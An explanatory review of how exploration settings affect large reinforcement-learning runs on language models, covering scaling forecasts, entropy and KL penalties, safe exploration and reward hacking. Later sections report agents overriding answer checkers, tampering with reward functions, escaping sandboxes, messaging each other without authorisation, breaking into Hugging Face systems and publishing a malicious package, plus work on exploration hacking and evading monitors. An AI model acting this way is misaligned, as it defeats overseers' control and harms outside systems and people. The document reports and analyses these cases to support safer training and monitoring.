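The most thorough attempt to predict large RLVR runs comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and they fitted the curve

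R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ),

where R₀ is the initial pass rate and C is the computing used so far. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the computing at which half the total gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness.

For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The first fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and refitting the curve to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within their 0.02 margin of error, which they based on three repetitions of a smaller run whose ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its forecast, which they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked up to 45,000.

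These tests are less demanding than a doubling or near-tripling of computing suggests. With the fitted constants for the longest run (M is 10,909 and B is 1.70), 93% of the total gain had arrived by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The curve therefore rose by at most about 3 percentage points in the second half, even assuming the model started from a pass rate of zero. A prediction of no further improvement would have had a fairly small error. For the larger model, the rise is at most about 6 points. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law fitted to the first half of the longest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything.

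The formula also assumes the same model, data and training method throughout, so it accounts for run length but not for the other differences between a pilot and a large run. A pilot that uses half the full budget is also very large.

Khatri and colleagues did not extrapolate an entropy coefficient or a sampling temperature, and their final recipe has neither an entropy term nor a KL penalty. The closest they came to testing an exploration setting was varying DAPO's upper limit on how much a token's probability can rise. Raising this limit increased the fitted performance ceiling up to a point, then reduced it. A poor value would therefore limit the model's performance however long the run lasted, and they give no rule for using a smaller model to find the best value.

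They chose a different loss function, CISPO, which caps a token's weight in the update instead of excluding tokens that pass the limit. Performance did not differ significantly between caps of 4, 5 and 8. For someone who has to choose a setting in advance, a method that tolerates a wide range of values may be more useful than an accurate forecast of the best value for a sensitive method.

### When the pilot picks the wrong setting

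Khatri and colleagues also give an example of two settings that change places. With a batch of 512 answers, the fitted curve reached half its total gain after 2,818 GPU-hours and had a ceiling of 0.605. With a batch of 2,048, it needed 10,909 hours to get halfway, but the ceiling was 0.645. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, which is an assumption, the curves give:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch of 512 | Pass rate, batch of 2,048 |
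|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 34,000 hours. An engineer who compared scores after 16,000 hours would choose the smaller batch and end up with the worse model. Comparing the fitted ceilings avoids this mistake, but the fit for the larger batch used data up to 50,000 hours.

Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each training step, but the larger batch did much better on separate test problems. The comparison is not equal, since the larger batch uses 2.7 times as many answers per step, but it does show that two runs can have nearly the same entropy curve and learn very different amounts.

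Some problems appeared only in longer runs. The baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers ran past the length limit. A pilot of 3,000 GPU-hours would have ended before then, although the rising share of cut-off answers might have given a warning. In runs with a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable once that share reached 10% to 15%.

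Other problems depended on the size of the model. Computing the final layer with higher numerical precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the full recipe, but it improved the larger one. Another loss function, GSPO, sometimes made training diverge, and restarting from an earlier saved version fixed this for the smaller model but not the larger one. However, the larger model was more stable in keeping its answers within the length limit, with fewer than 2% cut off.

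Khatri and colleagues' recipe still worked when they raised only the limit on answer length, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model learned more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling (0.645 instead of 0.610), and the early forecast proved accurate. This is some evidence that longer answers don't always require new exploration settings. However, the recipe had no entropy coefficient or target that could have become too large for the longer answers.

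There is less evidence on whether an entropy setting itself carries over from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues tie their entropy target to each run's initial entropy, and their method had the highest average score with both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. That is encouraging, but success across a doubling in size is weak evidence for how the method would work on a model a hundred times larger.

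### Predicting settings for value-based methods

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, extrapolated training settings for agents that learn the values of actions, such as DQN and SAC. They studied the updates-to-data ratio, the number of training updates per new step of experience. A higher ratio lets the agent learn more from each step but needs more computation, and it changes which learning rate and batch size work best.

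On four simulated bodies from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, the best learning rate was proportional to the ratio raised to the power −0.30, and the best batch size to the ratio raised to −0.33. If the ratio increases from 1 to 16, the best learning rate therefore falls to about 44% of its old value and the best batch size to about 40%. According to the fitted formulas, the agent then needs about 38% as much experience to reach the same score, but about two and a half times as much computation.

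Rybkin and colleagues fitted these rules at ratios from 1 to 8 and tested them at 0.5 and 16. In a separate test on all three benchmarks, they held back the two largest budgets and predicted the best ratio for each. They report that the predictions were reliable, but they show the agreement in plots and don't give a percentage error. Settings tuned at one ratio and reused at the others did worse than those the rules predicted.

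The four bodies shared each rule's exponents, but each body needed its own starting value. At a ratio of 1, the fitted learning rate was 0.000135 for Ant and 0.00186 for HalfCheetah, a factor of 14. An engineer with a new task would still have to run a pilot on that task, and could then use the rule to adjust the result for a larger budget.

The study covers 12 control tasks and keeps network size constant within each benchmark. Rybkin and colleagues did not examine how any exploration setting should change with the budget, including the coefficient or target of SAC's entropy term. Their method could be applied to that question by tuning the entropy target at several small budgets, fitting a curve, and testing its prediction at a budget not used in the fit.

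### Why short runs favour large steps

A noisy optimisation problem shows how a pilot can mislead even when the task stays exactly the same. Suppose a program tries to bring a number x from 10 to 0 by following the slope of x², and each measurement of the slope contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance from 0 is then:

| Step size | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
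|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.05 |

The large step gets close to the goal quickly but then keeps jumping back and forth around it. The small step is far behind after 50 steps but ends up more than three times as close, so anyone choosing between them from a 50-step pilot would pick the wrong one.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found the same pattern in PPO. Here the step is how far the policy moves between rounds of data collection, and the noise depends on how much data each round provides. They trained agents to move 512 simulated bodies, with five seeds per setting. Agents whose policies moved too far per round stopped improving early, even though the policies were still changing a lot.

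They then took an agent that had stopped improving and restricted its policy to stay closer to its earlier versions. It began to learn again at once and eventually did as well as agents trained that way from the start, so the network could still learn and the environment still provided what it needed to improve. When they loosened the restriction on a better agent, its performance dropped to the level where the first agent had stalled.

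Longer runs performed best with more data per unit of policy change (measured as KL divergence). In Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks, performance levelled off within ten billion steps under the standard configuration of 2,048 parallel simulations. With more than a million simulations, it kept rising up to a trillion steps.

An engineer could easily mistake such a plateau for a lack of exploration and raise the entropy coefficient, which would not address the cause. The main experiments kept the coefficient at 0.01, so they do not show whether that value is good for both short and long runs. The tasks also gave frequent rewards. Where rewards are rare, agents may still stop improving because they explore too little.

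The finding also complicates using clipping limits to control exploration, because raising DAPO's upper limit also allows larger policy changes. A value that usefully preserves variety in a short run might therefore be too loose for a long one. This could be one reason the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments rose and then fell as they raised the limit, although they did not test that explanation.

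A KL penalty can cause a different problem in long runs, because it tends to grow as training moves the policy away from a fixed reference model. In the earlier four-action example, moving the 0.97 probability from the reference's most likely action to another gives a KL divergence of 4.39 nats. If the other action turns out to be best, the policy incurs the resulting penalty at every such choice until the reference changes. Replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy reduces the penalty to zero.

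ProRL, a long RLVR run from 2025, used resets of this kind. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and relied on a KL penalty, resets and entropy controls to remain stable. Training produced solution strategies that the base model had lacked. The effect of a KL penalty over a long run therefore depends on both its coefficient and when the reference last changed.

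Resets aren't necessary in every long run. Khatri and colleagues trained for 7,400 steps without a KL penalty, and their run stayed stable while entropy declined. Their run and ProRL's differ in model, data and loss function, so we can't tell from comparing them which parts of ProRL's method a longer run would need.

### Agents that act over many turns

A model that answers a maths question writes one text and gets one reward, whereas an agent that uses tools may need 30 or more turns, each with a text and a response from the environment, before it gets a reward. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied two such settings in *EPO*: ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simulated science experiments through text commands, and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks.

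During PPO training on ScienceWorld, an agent's entropy swung sharply up and down instead of collapsing, while rewards stagnated. A remedy designed only to stop entropy from falling would not deal with the upward swings.

Xu and colleagues found that decreasing the entropy weight over the turns of an episode worked less well than keeping it constant. They had tried it because an agent might be expected to need variety early in a task and precision near the end. All turns use the same network, so an update meant for late turns also changes the agent's behaviour in early ones. That may explain the failure, but their account of it is inconsistent. They report in one place that entropy in late turns was nearly the same under both versions, and in another that it fell too fast under the decreasing weight. The experiment tested only decay within an episode, so it doesn't show that entropy should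 stay constant over the whole of training.

Their own method, EPO, adds a penalty when a token's entropy lies too far above or below the average of all previous training steps. These are the success rates after training had settled, on familiar kinds of task and with three seeds:

| Environment and algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
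| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

The first row shows a large improvement, but GRPO already solved most ScienceWorld tasks without EPO, so long episodes with a single final reward don't make training fail under every algorithm. On ALFWorld, where Xu and colleagues used a smaller model, GRPO gained much more from EPO than PPO did. An engineer could not have predicted from one row how much EPO would help in another.

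Xu and colleagues also argue that the problem grows with the number of turns. In the worst case, each turn adds a deviation in entropy that persists in all later turns. If each deviation has size 1, the total after T turns is 1 + 2 + … + T, or T(T + 1)/2, compared with T if each deviation is corrected immediately. Over 20 turns, persistence makes the total 10.5 times as large. This growth has not been measured here, and EPO's penalty discourages deviations without ruling them out. Still, the argument is a reason to test entropy control on episodes as long as those in the planned run.

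EPO may need adjustment for longer runs. It averages entropy over the entire training history, like the signal in the drift-aware schedule AES, so the average responds more and more slowly. A new step has a weight of slightly under 1% after 120 training steps, roughly the length of these experiments, and less than 0.1% after 1,200. If the agent then needed much lower entropy to finish a task precisely, the penalty would hold entropy near a level from much earlier in training.

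### Exploration as the model's own behaviour

With epsilon-greedy, the trainer replaces a fraction of the agent's actions, set by epsilon, with random ones. Setting epsilon to zero removes the random actions. If epsilon is 0.05 and a task takes 30 decisions, an average of 1.5 of them will be random, however capable the agent is. An engineer who uses the same epsilon for a more capable agent therefore knows how many random choices to expect, but not how useful they will be.

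A language model explores by sampling from its own policy. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and can either read the error log first or start rewriting the code. If a model sampled at a temperature of 1 reads the log first in 90% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts will include the other approach at least once. If a more capable model at the same temperature reads the log first in 99.9% of attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will include the other approach. Reading the log first may be the better choice, but if it isn't, training will rarely include the attempts needed to correct it.

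A capable model can also explore within a single attempt, for example by trying one method, noticing a contradiction, and switching to another. Entropy doesn't measure this kind of exploration. A model that always tried the same three methods in the same order would have an entropy of zero, yet it would examine more possibilities than one that chose a single method at random. Trying several methods helps the model solve the problem at hand, but identical attempts earn identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal.

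How a model explores in this sense depends on its earlier training, its instructions and what it infers about the task. A model that knows which test would be most informative can explore far more efficiently than one that acts at random. But because exploration depends on these things, the engineer no longer fully controls it through a numerical setting. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models can be fine-tuned to explore in ways that limit what they learn from training, but did not find current models doing this spontaneously.

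A pilot with a weaker model can show whether the software works and whether entropy stays near its target, but not which strategies a stronger model will use. To learn that, the engineer must sample attempts from the stronger model on tasks of the planned length, with the planned tools, and count the different approaches. The engineer must repeat the count during training because each update can change which approaches the model tends to use.

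## Harm done while exploring and harm learned through exploring

Engineers usually tune exploration settings for the final score, which doesn't measure the damage an agent does during training. An agent can cause harm with a single exploratory action. It can also discover a harmful way to earn reward and keep using it after training ends. Making the agent less random gives limited protection against the first problem and may make the second worse.

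### How little a small epsilon protects

Suppose an agent has ten actions at every step, one of them is disastrous, and the agent takes it only through a random draw. With epsilon at 0.01, the risk is 1 in 1,000 per step. The chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%:

| Epsilon | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.996% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
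| 0.01 | 63% | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Cutting epsilon to a tenth only lets the agent take ten times as many steps at the same total risk. To keep that risk below 1%, a run can include no more than about 0.1 random actions on average, whatever the schedule. About nine runs in ten would then include no random actions, so the agent would hardly explore.

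A falling epsilon doesn't avoid the problem. If epsilon is 1/t at step t, the chance of disaster is 53% after 1,000 steps, 76% after a million and 94% after a trillion. It approaches 100% if draws are independent and the disastrous action is always available, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit. If epsilon is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite and the chance of disaster never exceeds 16%, but the agent makes only a finite number of random choices.

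A schedule that satisfies the GLIE condition must try every action infinitely often, so it cannot guarantee that the agent never takes a fatal one. SARSA's convergence proof avoids this conflict by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out fatal actions.

The calculation also covers only harm from a single action. If a disaster requires five particular actions in a row, random draws at an epsilon of 0.01 produce the sequence about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But a capable policy can carry out such a sequence deliberately, even with epsilon at zero. OpenAI warns in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It paused internal access to one such model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

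### Constraints, filters and simulators

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to explore without unacceptable damage. A common approach gives every step a cost as well as a reward, and looks for the policy with the highest return whose average cost stays within a limit. The standard algorithm maximises

reward − λ × cost,

and raises the weight λ when measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. Soft Actor-Critic adjusts its entropy coefficient in the same way.

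This rule raises λ only after harm has happened, so the agent has to do damage before the weight is large enough to discourage it. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, λ starts at zero and the step size is 0.01. An episode with a cost of 60 raises λ to 0.35, and another with a cost of 40 raises it to 0.50. Because the limit applies to the average cost, it can also allow rare but severe harm. An agent with no cost in 39 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the fortieth averages exactly 25, which meets the limit. That may be acceptable for scratched furniture but not for injuries.

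*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The benchmark measures the safety cost per step over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. Ordinary algorithms earned more reward but incurred high costs. Versions with an adjustable λ roughly kept to the cost limit, while a method designed to respect the limit at every update often exceeded it.

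Two agents can test as equally safe after training even if one did much more damage during it. Suppose each trains for 10,000 episodes and ends at a cost of 25 per episode. If the first agent's cost was 25 throughout, its total is 250,000, while if the second's started at 100 and fell steadily to 25, its total is 625,000.

Developers of language models seldom publish violation rates during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is an exception, plotting two such rates for a run that contributed to an internal research model. Attempts to probe off-limits parts of the environment and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as training progressed.

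An action filter checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In the ten-action example with epsilon at 0.01, a filter that blocks 99% of disastrous actions reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000 per step, which still leaves a 63% chance of disaster over 100,000 steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a filter for language-model agents. When a classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape a test environment, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version it uses in reinforcement learning so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

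A more cautious method starts from actions that engineers know to be safe and widens the range only as far as the data allow. Suppose a robot arm must never press with more than 60 newtons. It measures 20 newtons at a speed of 1 metre per second, and its engineers assume that force rises by at most 50 newtons for each extra metre per second. The arm can then safely try 1.8 metres per second. If it measures only 30 newtons there, it can try 2.4. This protects the arm's surroundings throughout learning, but only if force never rises faster than the engineers assumed.

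Engineers can also train the agent in a simulator first, where early mistakes waste only computing time. The agent may then learn to rely on errors in the simulator, and its first actions in the real world still carry some risk. Developers of language-model agents run the model's commands in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit harm only as long as they contain the agent.

### How a loophole becomes a habit

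Reward hacking is much older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a boat-racing agent with a badly specified reward that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

An agent finds such a loophole by exploring. Suppose a language model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and in one attempt out of 10,000 it edits the tests instead. In a million attempts, it would do this about 100 times even if training never reinforced the behaviour, so it is practically certain to find the loophole.

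GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly on harder tasks. In a group of eight answers, the hack's advantage is 2.65 if it alone earns a reward, but 0.38 if six honest answers also pass. The hack therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement when the model cannot otherwise solve the question.

Difficulty also matters after training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five trained models in text games with deliberately placed loopholes. Across most models and games, the share of attempts that used a loophole rose steadily with difficulty. Instructions to obey the rules reduced this hacking but did not eliminate it. Models that kept their memory between games tended to hack again once they had started.

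Reducing exploration late in training doesn't remove a hack that the policy already prefers. An engineer who lowers the sampling temperature to make behaviour more reliable would also make the hack more frequent. If a model chooses the hack in 60% of cases and the honest method in 40%, and the choice depends on a single token, halving the temperature raises the hack's share to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the model always hacks.

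*Countdown-Code* (2026) found this pattern in a model trained on written examples and then with reinforcement learning. The model hacked in 96.3% of cases when it always took the most likely token, but in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Each time, it overrode the function that checks its answer. A second model, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed little with temperature. The experiment varied the temperature only after training, so it doesn't show whether more exploration during training would have led to more hacking.

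A model can carry habits from one environment into others. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because some other training tasks did. It also added many caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments.

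Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

This is strong evidence that rewarding hacks can cause wider misbehaviour, because the comparison includes the model's own earlier version. But all 80 environments were exploitable, a far higher share than in an ordinary training mix. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in the spring, it flagged over 10% for problems including hacks, broken tasks and wrong configurations. The tests also don't show how often the model would behave this way on real computers, because another language model simulated the results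 of every command.

### What a KL penalty can limit

A KL penalty might discourage hacks that the reference model rarely produces. When rewards are 0 or 1, the best policy under the penalty is the reference model with the probability of every rewarded answer multiplied by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient, and all probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model.

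Suppose the reference model hacks in 0.1% of attempts. It solves an easy task honestly in 10% of attempts and a hard one in 0.001%. Hacks and honest solutions both earn a reward of 1:

| Coefficient β | Easy task: honest | Easy task: hack | Hard task: honest | Hard task: hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.4% | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 95% |

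On the easy task, the penalty keeps hacks rare at all three coefficients because honest solutions were already a hundred times more common and the penalty preserves that ratio. It also preserves the ratio on the hard task, where the hack was a hundred times more common than the honest solution. Only the largest coefficient keeps the hack below 1% there, but it also reduces honest success on the easy task to less than half. At 0.001, the coefficient in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the ideal policy would hack the hard task 99% of the time.

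Learned scores cause another problem. Many developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained others to imitate it. As a language model learned to satisfy an imitation, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. They fitted the curve

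true score = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants. With a at 1 and b at 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats. It falls to 1.3 at 64 nats and to zero at 148.

A limit on the divergence would help if engineers knew where the true score peaks, but finding that point requires measuring the true score. In these experiments, a KL penalty let the model earn a higher imitation score at a given divergence without measurably improving the true score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

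Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail even when the policy barely moves. Whether it does depends on how often the score makes very large errors. Suppose the chance that the score overrates an answer by more than x is 1/x², which is a heavy-tailed distribution. A policy can then shift a little probability to the most overrated answers:

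| Answers favoured | Their share in the new policy | KL divergence | Average error, heavy tail | Highest possible average error, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by more than 10,000 | 1% | 0.128 nats | at least 100 | 1.6 |
| Overrated by more than 1 million | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | at least 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Overrated by more than 100 million | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | at least 10,000 | 1.07 |

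With the heavy tail, the error grows while the divergence shrinks, so no fixed coefficient can make the penalty outweigh the gain from exploiting the error. At least 99% of the policy's answers are as good as before, but the score rises enormously without any real improvement. The last column assumes instead that the chance of a large error falls exponentially, with an average error of 1 under the reference policy, so a small divergence allows only a small increase.

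Kwa and colleagues also examined several open reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. Their theorem identifies a possible failure but doesn't show that current reward models have it. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary RLVR, because rewards of 0 or 1 can't contain enormous errors. The danger there comes from hard tasks on which the reference model is more likely to hack the reward than to succeed.

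### Experiments on entropy, temperature and KL weight

More exploration makes a model more likely to discover a hack, but an entropy term also keeps the policy from concentrating on it. If a hack earns 1.2 and an honest solution earns 1.0, the two-action formula gives the hack a probability of 88% at an entropy coefficient of 0.1 and 60% at 0.5. More exploration could therefore increase or decrease hacking overall.

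No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled this by varying the entropy coefficient, the training temperature or the KL weight on tasks with known loopholes and counting the hacks. The closest is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which trained models on programming problems with a reward based on the entropy of their own tokens. Runs at sampling temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 all collapsed into short answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, accuracy peaked at 16.0% and ended at 12.7%. The KL penalty produced short answers where the baseline had produced answers of the maximum length, but it did not raise final accuracy. None of these settings prevented the failure, although the reward did not measure correctness.

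*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports success with a preset schedule. Its speech model learned to hack the reward by cutting recordings short. Lowering the reward temperature, which concentrates the model on high-scoring outputs, made hacking more likely. The developers therefore started the temperature at 1 and lowered it linearly to a preset minimum. They also changed the learning-rate schedule, and hacking became much less frequent. The result supports the idea that concentrating too early is dangerous, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

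Rewarding diversity can lead to reward hacking. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems a model can earn a diversity reward much more easily than a reward for correctness. It may then neglect the task, even if the diversity reward in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper's remedy includes encouraging diversity early in training and later relying more on what the model has learned.

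Engineers could also intervene directly on the hacks. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising every hack a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead stores what the model learns from detected hacks in a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. The method also prevented some hacks that the monitors could not detect, though the researchers tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

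Better measurements may come from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more common. To apply it to exploration, researchers would still need runs that differ only in an exploration setting. Comparisons between finished models can't replace such runs, because the models differ in far more than how they explored. This limits what can be learned about exploration from the hacking rates in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (December 2026), which came from the security company Gray Swan and ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

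### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the environments, but the agents found ways to reach the internet and message each other. In July, during tests of the models' hacking ability, agents did both again and also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

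OpenAI identifies four patterns behind this: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that used more reasoning effort sometimes turned to riskier strategies, a form of exploration that epsilon and entropy coefficients don't directly control.

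OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI writes only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, and does not name a sampling temperature, entropy coefficient or other exploration setting as a cause. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier training therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

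In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic concludes that the models disregarded or misread evidence that the internet was real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

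Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of this biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. It identified no single root cause and did not attribute the incidents to an exploration setting. It also searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

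In both companies' accounts, the damage depended heavily on what the agents could reach. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in its test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off for these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

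### Pauses and new limits on training

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. The incident made work on safeguards more urgent, as did early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and suspended outside security tests of unreleased models. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

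InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines developers should avoid rewarding hacks, test sandboxes by attacking them, and monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each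 safety case, any one of whom could veto the run.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access as the responsible approach for frontier models. During training, OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Sandboxes can also fail. Teams of agents that OpenAI set to attack its new defences found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

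Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in one episode out of 10,000, and the sandbox stops 99% of these tries. A run of a million episodes then has a 63% chance of at least one escape. If the model tries a tenth as often, or the sandbox lets through a tenth as many tries, the chance falls to about 10%. This assumes that the tries are independent. In July, OpenAI's agents told one another about the weaknesses they found, so one discovery could help many later agents get out.
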